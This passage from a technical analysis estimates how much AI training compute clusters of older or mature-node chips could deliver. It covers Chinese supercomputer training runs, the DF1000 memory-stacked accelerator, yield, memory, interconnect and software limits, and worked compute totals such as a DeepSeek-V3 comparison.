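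These corrections could plausibly halve the totals in the table, or reduce Summit's by two-thirds, but they don't close the gap with Gopher. A much larger reduction would require problems that the demonstrations show no sign of, such as nodes failing several times as often as in the example, or a team being unable to get its software to work at this scale.

### Later training on Chinese supercomputers

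If the Chinese machines could train such large models, one might expect someone to have done it. Researchers still use Sunway and Tianhe, another Chinese line of supercomputers, for AI, but they do not seem to have published a completed training run anywhere near the size of GPT-3's.

*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of combustion in rocket engines that used 98,304 Sunway nodes. Neural networks replaced some of the slowest chemical calculations. The program reached 1.18 EFLOP/s in mixed precision, or 21.8% of peak. The networks were already trained, so this was not a training run, but it shows that another team could get about 20% of peak from nearly the whole machine. Guo and colleagues say the chip runs slower because it lacks special circuits for functions such as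 exponentials, which neural networks use between matrix multiplications.

The evidence from Tianhe includes small-scale language-model training. According to *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026), the new-generation Tianhe uses the MT-3000 chip, which has four separate clusters of cores. In *LifeTrain*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 1,024 of these clusters, equivalent to 256 chips. The system processed 112,790 tokens per second, and each cluster ran at 97% of its speed in a job a quarter of the size.

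By the six-operation rule, that is about 4.5 TFLOP/s per cluster, or 18 TFLOP/s per chip, similar to the lower estimates for language models on the V100. Each cluster's peak is 16.2 TFLOP/s by the usual convention, which counts a multiply-and-add as two operations, so utilization is 27%. Lu and colleagues give the peak as 8.1 TFLOP/s, which would make utilization 55%, but their measurements of matrix multiplication show that they count each multiply-and-add as one operation.

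This is a good result for a chip with so little bandwidth. Each cluster had 20 GB of usable memory, about 30 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and 3.7 GB/s for communication with other clusters. The team avoided tensor parallelism because its constant communication made training about 20% slower. It also scheduled parameter updates and recomputation for when the cores would otherwise be idle.

A 70-billion-parameter model ran much more slowly, at 233 tokens per second on 96 clusters, or 6% of peak. The main cause was probably the small batch. With 48 pipeline stages and only 16 microbatches, the formula gives almost three times as much idle time as working time. Without that idle time, utilization would have been about 24%, close to the smaller model's result.

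Lu and colleagues' longest reported run used 1.03 billion tokens and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than one seven-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. It confirmed that their scheduling did not change how the model learned, but it does not show that Tianhe can train reliably for months. The MT-3000's process node does not appear to be public, so its performance can't be attributed to 14nm manufacturing.

Some Chinese research has moved to hardware designed more specifically for AI. *SW-IntraCC*, by Zhao, Gu and colleagues, describes communication inside a Sunway AI accelerator card and gives large language models as the motivation. The team includes researchers at the centre that designed the Sunway machines. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports training models of atomic forces on two newer Chinese supercomputers, one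 with about 45,000 accelerators and the other with processors that use HBM.

The *BaGuaLu-2* system, also from Tsinghua, gives the clearest comparison with Sunway. Zhai and colleagues tested it on 12,288 GPUs from an unnamed vendor, each with a peak of 480 TFLOP/s and 64 GB of HBM. The cluster's total peak was 5.9 EFLOP/s, only about 10% higher than the 96,000 Sunway chips, but it sustained 2.012 EFLOP/s, twice what Sunway sustained. Faster memory and links, an eighth as many chips, and four more years of software development probably all contributed. Researchers who can get hardware like this have little reason to spend months training on Sunway, so the lack of a large published run there is only weak evidence that the machine could not do one.

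## How a 14nm chip made today may differ from the V100

Two Chinese 14nm chips show that speed depends on much more than the node. Sunway's SW26010-Pro has a 16-bit peak of 55.3 TFLOP/s, less than half the V100's. The DF1000, which the Shanghai company Dongfang Suanxin announced in July 2026, has a stated peak of 520 TFLOP/s, more than four times the V100's. A company starting now could improve on the V100, a 2017 design, by using newer ideas, but it might lack the factory, memory, links or software that NVIDIA and Google had.

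### The DF1000

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University, founded Dongfang Suanxin in 2024. *Nvidia’s future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) reports the company's specifications for the DF1000, which the table compares with those of the V100. *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* (ServerNews, 2026) gives the figures for the DF1000's planned successor, the DF2000.

| | V100 | DF1000 | DF2000 (planned) |
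|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 12nm | 14nm | 14nm |
| Peak 16-bit throughput | 125 TFLOP/s | 520 TFLOP/s | 1,000 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 6.4 TB/s | 15 TB/s |
| Operations per byte needed to stay busy | almost 140 | 81 | 67 |
| Chip-to-chip links | 300 GB/s, both directions together | 900 GB/s, direction not stated | 1,600 GB/s, direction not stated |

Unlike the V100, the DF1000 uses BF16 and has no HBM. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) cites a comparison with NVIDIA's H100, a 4nm chip that began shipping in 2022. The comparison supports claims that the DF1000 rivals 4nm chips in memory bandwidth, which is nearly twice the H100's, but not in peak throughput, which is 52.6% of the H100's.

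The company also describes the chip as "software-defined", meaning it can rearrange its computing units and data paths to suit each task, which is meant to raise utilization. Large training runs on V100s used only about 15% to 33% of peak performance, so higher utilization could be as valuable as a higher peak. The company doesn't appear to have published a utilization figure for training.

### Stacking memory on logic

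In the V100, the HBM sits beside the processor, and data travels sideways through the interposer. The memory stacks have to line up along the processor's edges, which limits how many wires can reach them. Dongfang Suanxin instead stacks DRAM, ordinary working memory, on top of the computing layer, according to 朱 (2026) in *WAIC·现场*. Wires can then run straight up from anywhere on the processor's surface.

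The connection relies on hybrid bonding, in which the factory aligns a wafer of processors with a wafer of memory and fuses the copper contacts on one directly to those on the other. Conventional packaging uses contacts tens of micrometres apart. Hybrid bonding reduces the spacing to less than a micrometre, according to *7天适配大模型、年底千卡级集群交付* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase (网易). The closer spacing makes room for more wires, which carry more data at once. The wires are also shorter, so they use less energy per bit. ServerNews reports that the company claims ten times as many vertical connections as traditional designs and five times the bandwidth for the same amount of memory.

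Little of this depends on the processor's node, so a mature-node builder can use stacking to improve on the V100. But the extra bandwidth helps inference more than training. When a trained model generates text, the chip rereads the model's parameters for every new token or small batch of tokens. A Dongfang Suanxin manager told 朱 that this phase often uses only 20% to 30% of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Training processes thousands of tokens together and uses each parameter many times per read. More bandwidth would still speed up attention and parameter updates, but large matrix multiplications would gain much less. Electronics For You's *ai chip stacks memory directly on compute layer* reports that the DF1000 lags behind current high-end accelerators in training, while the company claims parity with some Western chips on certain inference tasks.

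### How much silicon and power?

Dongfang Suanxin does not appear to have published the DF1000's die area, number of dies, memory capacity or power. Without the die area, an outsider can't tell whether its 520 TFLOP/s comes from a better design or from more silicon. At the V100's 0.153 TFLOP/s per square millimetre, 520 TFLOP/s would take about 3,400 mm² of logic. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the maximum size of a single logic die at about 850 mm², so the DF1000 would need four dies, each slightly larger than the V100's.

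There are some hints that the DF1000 contains several dies. 网易's launch report, *魏少军下场造芯！14nm超越4nm，东方算芯凭什么？* (2026), lists "Infinity Chiplet" among the company's three core technologies, and chiplets are dies that work together in one package. 快科技's *摆脱制程依赖！东方算芯3D AI芯片DF1000首次展出* (2026) describes a three-layer structure, presumably one layer of logic and two of memory, but does not give the number of dies in each layer.

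Better design could also explain part of the gain. Much of the V100's area goes to 32-bit and 64-bit cores, which a chip made only for AI training could mostly leave out. BF16's smaller multipliers would also save area.

Estimates of compute based on the number of wafers a factory can make depend heavily on how many dies the DF1000 has. If it has four V100-sized dies, a wafer of DF1000s provides about as much compute as a wafer of V100s. If it has only one or two, a wafer provides two to four times as much. Until someone measures the dies, it is safer to assume that compute per wafer has not changed.

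The power use of a current 14nm chip is just as uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* covers a November 2025 speech by Wei about a 14nm processor bonded to 18nm DRAM. It reports a throughput of 120 TFLOP/s and an efficiency of 2 TFLOP/s per watt. If both figures describe the same chip at full speed, it would use only 60 watts. The claimed efficiency is almost five times the V100's 0.42 TFLOP/s per watt.

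Tom's Hardware also calls the claimed performance much higher than that of NVIDIA's A100. That can only be true of efficiency, because the A100's 16-bit peak is more than 300 TFLOP/s. The article does not give the number format, and 2 TFLOP/s per watt is much more plausible for 8-bit arithmetic than for BF16. Wei did not confirm at the time that a working chip existed.

Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, a translation of the speech, contains neither figure. It includes Wei's claim that a computing centre with 10²¹ FLOP/s could use 85% less energy than one with "traditional architectures", at 57% of the cost. The translation doesn't define the traditional system, so readers can't check either percentage. At the DF1000's peak speed, such a centre would need 1.9 million DF1000 chips.

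The DF1000 would draw 260 watts at 2 TFLOP/s per watt, or about 1,250 watts at the V100's efficiency. The true figure is probably between the two, since stacking reduces the energy needed to move data much more than the energy needed for arithmetic. The 120 TFLOP/s may have been the speed of a single die, though this is a guess. Four such dies would provide 480 TFLOP/s, close to the DF1000's 520, which would fit the estimate from die area.

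### Deliveries and use in training

In July, the company told Chen that it expected to start shipping by the end of 2026. By mid-October, 网易 reported that a customer already had a training cluster with 128 DF1000s and that a cluster of about 1,000 would follow by the end of the year. Guo Wei, a vice-president of the company, said the first cluster was doing real training work and had run for 72 hours without interruption. The company has not named the customer, which is apparently a cloud provider.

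That is evidence of a working product, but not yet of a large training run, and it comes almost entirely from the seller. In 72 hours at peak speed, 128 chips could perform 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. At 20% to 30% utilization, they would perform 3.5 to 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, between 1% and 2% of GPT-3's training compute.

A cluster of 1,000 DF1000s would be a much better test. Its peak of 0.52 EFLOP/s would slightly exceed that of the 4,096 TPU v3s that trained Gopher. If a customer publishes the number of chips, duration and amount of training for a long run on such a cluster, an analyst could calculate the DF1000's sustained throughput in the same way as for GPT-3.

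### The limits of stacking

According to TrendForce, Wei acknowledged that stacking layers of silicon often lowers manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work. He also said that limited access to advanced nodes remains the Chinese industry's fundamental constraint and the ceiling on its performance.

When a factory bonds whole wafers, it can't choose which dies to put together, so some good processors end up under bad memory. If 45% of the processors work, 90% of the dies in each memory layer work, and each bonding step succeeds 95% of the time, then 33% of the finished stacks work with two memory layers and 18% with six. These percentages are illustrative, and memory makers can repair some defects with spare cells, but each added layer still lowers the yield.

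Heat is another limit. In the DF1000's arrangement, a cooler on top would have to draw the processor's heat through the memory, and DRAM cells lose their charge faster when hot. *都叫3D芯片，为什么是三门不同的生意？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), quotes a chip specialist who warns that logic and memory dies also differ in size and temperature, which can warp the stack as it heats and cools. An executive at a company that makes stacked chips told Leiphone that four to six layers is a realistic range for now.

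A designer can work around these problems by running the processor more slowly or using less memory, but both reduce the advantage over the V100. The planned DF2000 will be a test because it is supposed to double the DF1000's throughput on the same node, which probably requires either more silicon or much denser arithmetic.

### Other chips on these nodes, and Huawei's Ascend

Other candidates include Enflame's first training chip, reportedly made on a 12nm line, and Baidu's first Kunlun, reportedly made on a 14nm line. Neither company seems to have published a training run on these chips close to the size of GPT-3's, so the NVIDIA and Google records remain much better evidence of sustained throughput.

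Huawei's Ascend chips are more prominent, but training a large model on them would reveal little about how much arithmetic a 14nm chip can deliver, because they are made on more advanced processes. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is limited to 5nm- to 7nm-class processes. SMIC makes the current Ascend 950 on a process that can fit 113 million transistors per square millimetre, whereas the V100 averages 26 million across its die. Many of the processor dies in the earlier Ascend 910C came from TSMC.

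Huawei's experience is still useful for judging problems that do not depend on the node, such as a shortage of HBM or immature software. Chinese developers have been slow to train on domestic chips of any kind. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported in June that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, though some developers were experimenting with it. Pre-training is the most demanding phase. But Chinese companies have had access to NVIDIA chips, so they have had less reason to work through the problems of domestic ones than a builder with no alternative would.

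### Factory yields

NVIDIA and Google could rely on TSMC to make very large dies in quantity. A less experienced factory has more defects, and large dies suffer most because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly and at random, then

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit area)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44% of dies the size of the V100's would have no defect, compared with fewer than 2% at 0.5 defects per square centimetre. A standard 300mm wafer has room for about 63 such dies, so the number without defects would fall from 28 per wafer to one. These defect rates are examples, not measurements from any factory.

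A sensible builder would reduce this loss by including spare parts, so that a chip can still work with some defects (NVIDIA uses 80 of the V100's 84 blocks of cores). The builder could also make smaller dies. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would yield about 19 defect-free dies of 400 mm², which together would have roughly as much compute as nine or ten V100s. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this for the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 mm² instead of the 910C's two of about 665 mm².

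Poor yield reduces the number of working chips and makes each one more expensive, but doesn't slow them down. Smaller dies need more links and packaging to match one large die. For a Chinese builder, bonding logic to memory on a large scale may be harder than making the processors. Tom's Hardware describes China's 14nm-class production lines as strong, but bonding at that scale would be a new capability.

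### Doing without HBM

A builder who cannot buy HBM could try stacking, as Dongfang Suanxin has, or use conventional memory, which Huawei has tested on a large scale. Epoch AI reports that two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 have the same processor dies but different memory. The 950DT has 4 TB/s of bandwidth, while the 950PR has only 1.6 TB/s and probably uses memory similar to that in phones and laptops. Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill, the phase of inference in which a model processes a prompt. Prefill resembles the forward pass of training because the chip processes many tokens at once.

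The loss would probably be significant but not fatal for a V100-class chip. With Sunway's memory, which has about a third of the V100's bandwidth, such a chip would need over 400 operations per byte to stay busy. The main matrix multiplications in GPT-3 involve roughly 800 or more per byte for a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, even when split across eight chips, provided that each chip reads every number from memory only once.

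Other steps would slow down almost in proportion to memory bandwidth. In Gopher's training, attention, parameter updates and miscellaneous work took 16% of the time. If memory bandwidth limited all of these steps and fell to a third, they would take three times as long, and training speed would fall by about a quarter. If such steps took a third of the time, which is possible with less optimized software, training speed would fall by 40%.

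Tianhe's MT-3000 chip provides a rough check. Each of its clusters of cores needs about 540 operations per byte to reach peak speed, more than this hypothetical chip, yet Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on it at 27% of peak. A builder can also usually afford more memory if it is conventional, and so recompute less.

If the builder uses HBM, the supply of HBM may limit the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories can supply enough in 2026 for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each, out of a total of 1.5 million Ascends. The same memory would equip 720,000 chips with 32 GB each, as in the higher-memory version of the V100. A country without a memory industry would have to import HBM, stockpile it or do without it.

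### Slower links

Fast links matter most for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips. In a GPT-3-sized model split across eight chips, each chip sends about 350 MB per layer for every sequence of 2,048 tokens. This takes 2.3 milliseconds over the V100's 150 GB/s links, while the arithmetic takes about 71 milliseconds at 39 TFLOP/s, the speed Shoeybi and colleagues measured on a single V100.

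If each chip had only a 6.25 GB/s network connection, sending the data would take 56 milliseconds. Training would be about 40% slower unless the chips could calculate while sending data. The slowdown is larger for narrower models, because narrowing a model's layers reduces arithmetic more than communication.

Builders can avoid much of this overhead by using pipeline parallelism instead, as the Tianhe team did, but this requires larger batches. More memory per chip would help, since each chip could hold more layers.

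Chinese companies seem likely to keep some fast links between chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips in one high-bandwidth system, while NVIDIA's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs, and says this may be the area where Huawei is most competitive. Dongfang Suanxin also sells a 64-chip system. 爱集微's *破局算力桎梏、架构换道超车* (2026) adds that the DF1000 follows OAM 2.0, a standard for accelerator modules, so it should fit servers that Chinese manufacturers already make.

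### Starting with new software

By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, NVIDIA had spent more than a decade developing CUDA, the software that developers use to program its GPUs. Google had designed its compiler together with the TPU. A builder with a new chip has to write equivalent software or adapt existing code. Epoch AI considers the software for Huawei's Ascend chips far less mature than CUDA, and expects the chips to perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest as a result.

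Tests of the V100 suggest how much poor tuning can lower a chip's utilization. On a single V100, utilization was 9% in one 2019 test and 30% in NVIDIA's. At 9%, training GPT-3 would take more than twice as much chip-time as OpenAI needed. Later tuning can recover such losses, so measurements from a chip's first year may not reliably predict its performance in its third year.

Today's builder starts with some advantages. The main methods for splitting a model across chips are public, and so is much of the code. Dongfang Suanxin told 网易 that it had adapted mainstream models for training in seven days, including one with 130 billion parameters, and that the chip had passed tests of 11 basic BF16 operations. A small number of operations take up most of a large language model's computing time, so those 11 could cover a lot of the work. But making a model run fast on thousands of chips is much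 harder than getting it to run at all.

Missing HBM and immature software often cause overlapping delays, so multiplying the two losses may overestimate the total slowdown. Sunway had neither HBM nor NVIDIA's software, yet BaGuaLu almost matched GPT-3's utilization on it, but this required a team that could write its own software for the chip. For a builder without such a team, the delay before the first successful run could matter more than the lower speed.

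## Estimating what a mature-node cluster could train

To estimate what a cluster could train, an analyst can take a speed from the historical record and add one term, the share of time running, to the formula for a run's compute:

total FLOP = chips × sustained throughput per chip × seconds × share of time running

The last input is availability, the fraction of calendar time during which the job is making lasting progress. Repairs, restarts and work lost in crashes all reduce it.

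The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use nearly the same calculation, with peak throughput multiplied by average utilization in place of sustained throughput. If the number of chips changes during a run, the guidelines split the run into periods and add up the results. This is useful for a builder whose factory is still delivering chips. A cluster with 4,000 chips for the first 40 days and 10,000 for the next 60 provides 760,000 chip-days, compared with a million if it had 10,000 chips for all 100 days.

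The guidelines' examples assume 50% utilization for NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which is too high for older chips. Ten thousand V100s at 50% of peak would perform 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, two and a half times as much as at the speed OpenAI measured for GPT-3.

### Choosing the inputs

The chip count should include only chips that work on the training job at the same time. It should exclude spares and chips that run finished models for users.

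An outsider who doesn't know how many chips a cluster has can estimate the number from its electricity use. The V100s that trained GPT-3 drew 330 watts each, including their share of the server's power. At that rate, 10,000 V100s need 3.6 megawatts with the 10% overhead of OpenAI's data centre, or 5.2 megawatts with the 59% overhead that Patterson and colleagues give as the US average for 2020. A cluster that draws 3.6 megawatts could therefore have from 6,900 to 10,000 V100s. The range is wider for a new chip such as the DF1000, because its maker hasn't published its power use.

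However, a cluster's electricity use is a poor guide to its training speed. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s and then on 2,048 (*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, 2024). Speed per chip fell by 37% because the chips spent more time waiting for data from each other, but power per chip fell by only 6%.

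Estimates of sustained throughput should come from a real training run on a similar chip, with a model and cluster of similar size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual utilization for language models at 20% to 60%. Utilization for language models on V100s is 15% to 33%, which is at the low end of that range or below it. A reasonable estimate of sustained throughput for a V100-class chip is 18 to 38 TFLOP/s.

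Erben and colleagues report that large training runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely ever to exceed a year. The examples below use 100 days. A company that expects to have faster chips next year has a reason to keep its runs short, but a builder who can't get better chips has less reason to stop. A 200-day case, which doubles the total compute, is also worth calculating for such a builder.

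An analyst can easily count downtime twice. If they calculate sustained throughput by dividing a run's total compute by its number of chips and calendar days, the result already includes downtime, so availability should be set to 100%. Throughput from short demonstrations, such as those on Summit and Sunway, does not include the downtime of a long run and needs a separate correction.

For a cluster that nobody has inspected, the number of chips is the largest uncertainty, since plausible values may differ by a factor of 100. Once that number is known, the largest uncertainty is usually the speed per chip. Errors multiply, so if all four inputs are 20% too high, the estimate is about double the true figure.

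### Four speeds and three cluster sizes

The table shows how much computation clusters of different sizes could do in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) of continuous running. The first three speeds come from BaGuaLu's test on Sunway, OpenAI's measurement for GPT-3, and the 2018 climate project on Summit. The fourth assumes that a chip with the DF1000's advertised peak of 520 TFLOP/s reaches 30% utilization.

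| Speed per chip | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway, 10.4 TFLOP/s | 9.0 × 10²² | 9.0 × 10²³ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-3, 24.6 TFLOP/s | 2.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Summit in 2018, 38.45 TFLOP/s | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 520-TFLOP/s chip at 30%, 156 TFLOP/s | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

For example, 10,000 chips at GPT-3's speed give

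10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ s = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is almost seven times GPT-3's training compute and about four times Gopher's.

The Sunway speed is a pessimistic estimate for a V100-class chip, because Sunway's chip has less than half the V100's peak speed and no HBM. The estimate is more appropriate for a cluster whose chips have similar weaknesses.

The Summit speed comes from an image model, but it is realistic for language models too. Gopher's training ran at 37 TFLOP/s of useful work per chip, on chips with almost the same peak speed as the V100. The 38.45 TFLOP/s figure may leave out some communication. Laanait and colleagues report that the climate project's speed per GPU fell by about 9% as the job grew to 4,560 nodes, and the job's sustained speed works out to roughly 36.5 TFLOP/s per GPU. Using 36.5 instead would lower the third row by 5%.

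The last row is the most speculative. According to 崔 (2026), in *每秒520万亿次浮点运算 我国自研AI芯片取得架构突破*, the company released the chip together with software that works with the main AI programming frameworks. But the best support for 30% utilization comes from a different chip with a similar peak. Zhai and colleagues reached 35% on their 12,288 GPUs with a mixture-of-experts model of 1.04 trillion parameters. A new chip could do much worse at first. At 9%, the utilization of a poorly tuned V100 in a 2019 test, 10,000 of the 520-TFLOP/s chips would deliver 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than V100s would at the Summit speed.

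The column for 100,000 chips assumes that chips run as fast in a huge cluster as in a smaller one. The nearest precedent is BaGuaLu's short test on 96,000 Sunway chips. Fernandez and colleagues found that, with the batch fixed at 32 sequences, utilization fell from 40% on two servers to less than 15% on 32, even with the best way of splitting the model at each size. If utilization fell by a similar proportion, 100,000 chips that would otherwise run at GPT-3's speed would deliver about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 2.1 × 10²⁵. Larger batches would avoid some of this loss, up to a point.

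### The effect of lower availability

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that GPU failures every three hours lowered utilization by only 1%, which implies that each failure set training back by about two minutes. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure about every five hours, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

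The time lost then depends on how quickly the operators recover. If each failure stops training for ten minutes, the smaller cluster loses about 3% of its time and the larger one about a third. If each failure stops training for an hour, the smaller cluster loses 20% and the larger one makes almost no progress. Chips from an inexperienced factory could fail more often than Meta's. At five times Meta's failure rate and ten minutes per failure, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose about 17% of its time.

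For 10,000 chips over 100 days, lower availability has the following effect:

| Share of time running | Sunway speed | GPT-3 speed | Summit speed | 520-TFLOP/s chip at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 90% | 8.1 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 70% | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 50% | 4.5 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |

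Even a very poor availability of 50% would change the total less than moving from GPT-3's speed to Sunway's. For 10,000 V100-class chips, a cautious estimate might use 18 TFLOP/s and 70% availability, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A favourable estimate might use the Summit speed and the 97% availability that Google achieved for Gemini, which gives 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is most likely between 1 and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

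### Would present software make V100s faster?

Training software has improved a lot since 2020, so V100s might now run faster than they did for GPT-3. But developers wrote much of the new software for newer chips, and some of it does not work on V100s.

FlashAttention is an important example. Ordinary attention code calculates a score for every pair of tokens, writes the whole table of scores to HBM, and reads it back for the next step. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that stay on the processor, which saves time and memory. The widely used FlashAttention-2 cannot run on V100s because their Tensor Cores multiply blocks of a different shape.

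*SparkAttention* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents replacement attention code for the V100. In the forward pass, the code reads from HBM three times instead of five and writes once instead of three times. On average, it was 4.55 times as fast in the forward pass and 3.44 times as fast in the backward pass as the attention code in PyTorch, a standard AI software library.

The gain for a whole training run would be much smaller. Xu and colleagues report an "end-to-end" speedup of 1.8, but they measured it on the forward pass of a single layer on one V100, with sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. The two forward speedups imply that attention had taken more than half of that layer's time. Attention took 8% of the time in Gopher's training, so making it four times as fast in a similar run would speed up the whole run by only about 6%.

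The memory savings could speed up training further by reducing recomputation, which took another 17% of Gopher's time. Removing all recomputation would bring the total speedup to about 30%, but chips with so little memory would probably still need some.

Fernandez and colleagues tested V100s with recent software by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 servers with eight V100s each. They used FP16 with loss scaling and an alternative to FlashAttention-2. Splitting the model among a few GPUs improved throughput, as it did on newer chips. They don't give a utilization percentage for the V100, but they report that switching to the A100 increased utilization.

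Fernandez and colleagues found that utilization fell from 60% on the A100 to 41% on the H100 because arithmetic had sped up more than communication. By that reasoning, the V100 should have had the highest utilization of the three, since it has more memory bandwidth and faster links relative to its arithmetic speed than the A100 does. They attribute its weaker result to a lack of optimized software and of hardware improvements that arrived with the A100, so better software could recover part of the gap, but someone would have to write it for an old chip.

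Even excellent software would not remove some limits. The V100s in the test had 32 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB for the A100s and H100s. Less memory means smaller batches on each chip, splitting the model across more chips, and more recomputation, all of which tend to lower useful speed.

The V100 also lacks BF16, so training is more likely to become unstable. (Fernandez and colleagues' table lists the V100's BF16 speed as 125 TFLOP/s, but that is its FP16 speed.) It cannot use FP8 either. This 8-bit format typically doubles a chip's peak throughput and halves the memory needed for each number, compared with 16-bit formats. FP8 now works for large training runs, so lacking it is a disadvantage that the V100 did not have in 2020.

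A new chip on a mature node could support both BF16 and FP8. An FP8 multiplier with three fraction bits needs about a quarter of the area of a BF16 multiplier.

Careful tuning could plausibly raise a large V100 run from GPT-3's 20% of peak to about 30%, which is close to the speed reached on Summit. An estimate above 40% would need evidence from a run of similar size. Applying the A100's 60% to the V100 would be a mistake, because it would mean 75 TFLOP/s, almost twice the highest recorded speed for a large language model on V100s.

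### DeepSeek-V3 on V100-class chips

A modern model makes these totals easier to interpret. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, so the six-operation rule gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Ten thousand V100-class chips would need 155 days for this at GPT-3's speed, 99 days at Summit's, or a year at Sunway's.

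DeepSeek did the main training in 54 days, using 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Each H800 performed about 340 TFLOP/s of useful work, as much as 14 V100s at GPT-3's speed or nine at the Summit speed. A builder would need between 18,000 and 29,000 V100-class chips to finish in the same time.

The six-operation rule leaves out some of the operations. It gives 222 billion per token, while *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 250 billion. The higher figure assumes sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the difference is presumably mostly attention. Using it raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the time to between 111 and 174 days.

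After the main training, DeepSeek used another 124,000 GPU-hours, or 5% more, to extend the model's context length and train it to follow instructions. Including these hours and using Zhao and colleagues' higher count and 90% availability gives an estimate of 130 to 202 days. This still excludes earlier research and smaller experiments, which DeepSeek leaves out of its published total.

#### Traffic between experts

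Like BaGuaLu's model on Sunway, DeepSeek-V3 sends tokens across the network to experts on other servers. In most layers, each token goes to eight of 256 experts.

Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, or 14 KB in a 16-bit format. Sending it to eight experts and back creates 229 KB of network traffic per layer in the forward pass and about the same in the backward pass. Over the 58 layers that have experts, the total is 27 MB per token. At 6.25 GB/s per chip, the probable network bandwidth for GPT-3, the transfer takes 4.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 9 milliseconds at GPT-3's speed.

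If the chips could not calculate while they waited for data, this traffic would add about 73 days to the run on 10,000 chips. That is close to a worst case, because a token needs to cross the network only once to reach several experts in the same server, and DeepSeek arranged its training so that nearly all transfers happened during calculations.

V100s are not necessarily at a disadvantage here. The network links in one of Zhao and colleagues' examples carry 50 GB/s per chip, eight times the figure for GPT-3, but an H800 does 9 to 14 times as much work per second as a V100, so it has more data to send and receive. If DeepSeek's training cluster had 50 GB/s links, its balance between communication and arithmetic was about the same as a V100 cluster's. Hiding the traffic should then be about as difficult on V100s, but the builder would need software as good as DeepSeek's.

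#### Memory and stability

*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 1,250 GB in a 16-bit format. Storing them would require 40 V100s with 32 GB of memory each. Training usually requires 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to 10,000 GB, or 313 V100s, before counting activations.

A cluster of 10,000 V100s has 320,000 GB of memory in total, so the model would fit easily, but each chip has only 32 GB and can hold only a small piece of it. DeepSeek saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, but a builder whose chips have less memory might need it. Sudden increases in the load on particular experts would also be harder to handle than on the 64 GB GPUs used by Zhai and colleagues, who saw the load reach 2.6 times the average.

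DeepSeek reports that instability never forced it to return to an earlier version of the model. A builder using FP16 on V100s shouldn't count on that. Each return to a week-old version would add a week to the schedule, so five would add more than a month.

Together, these omissions make 99 days look optimistic, though none of them makes the run impossible. For a capable team, five to eight months on 10,000 V100-class chips seems more realistic, or about half that on 20,000 if the software scales well.

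### From chips to wafers

If an inspector has a chip factory's production records but no access to the data centre, they have to estimate the number of chips from the number of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips.

A 300mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 86 dies the size of the V100's 815 mm² if none were lost at the edge. Rectangular dies don't fit neatly on a round wafer, so a common approximation subtracts the partial ones:

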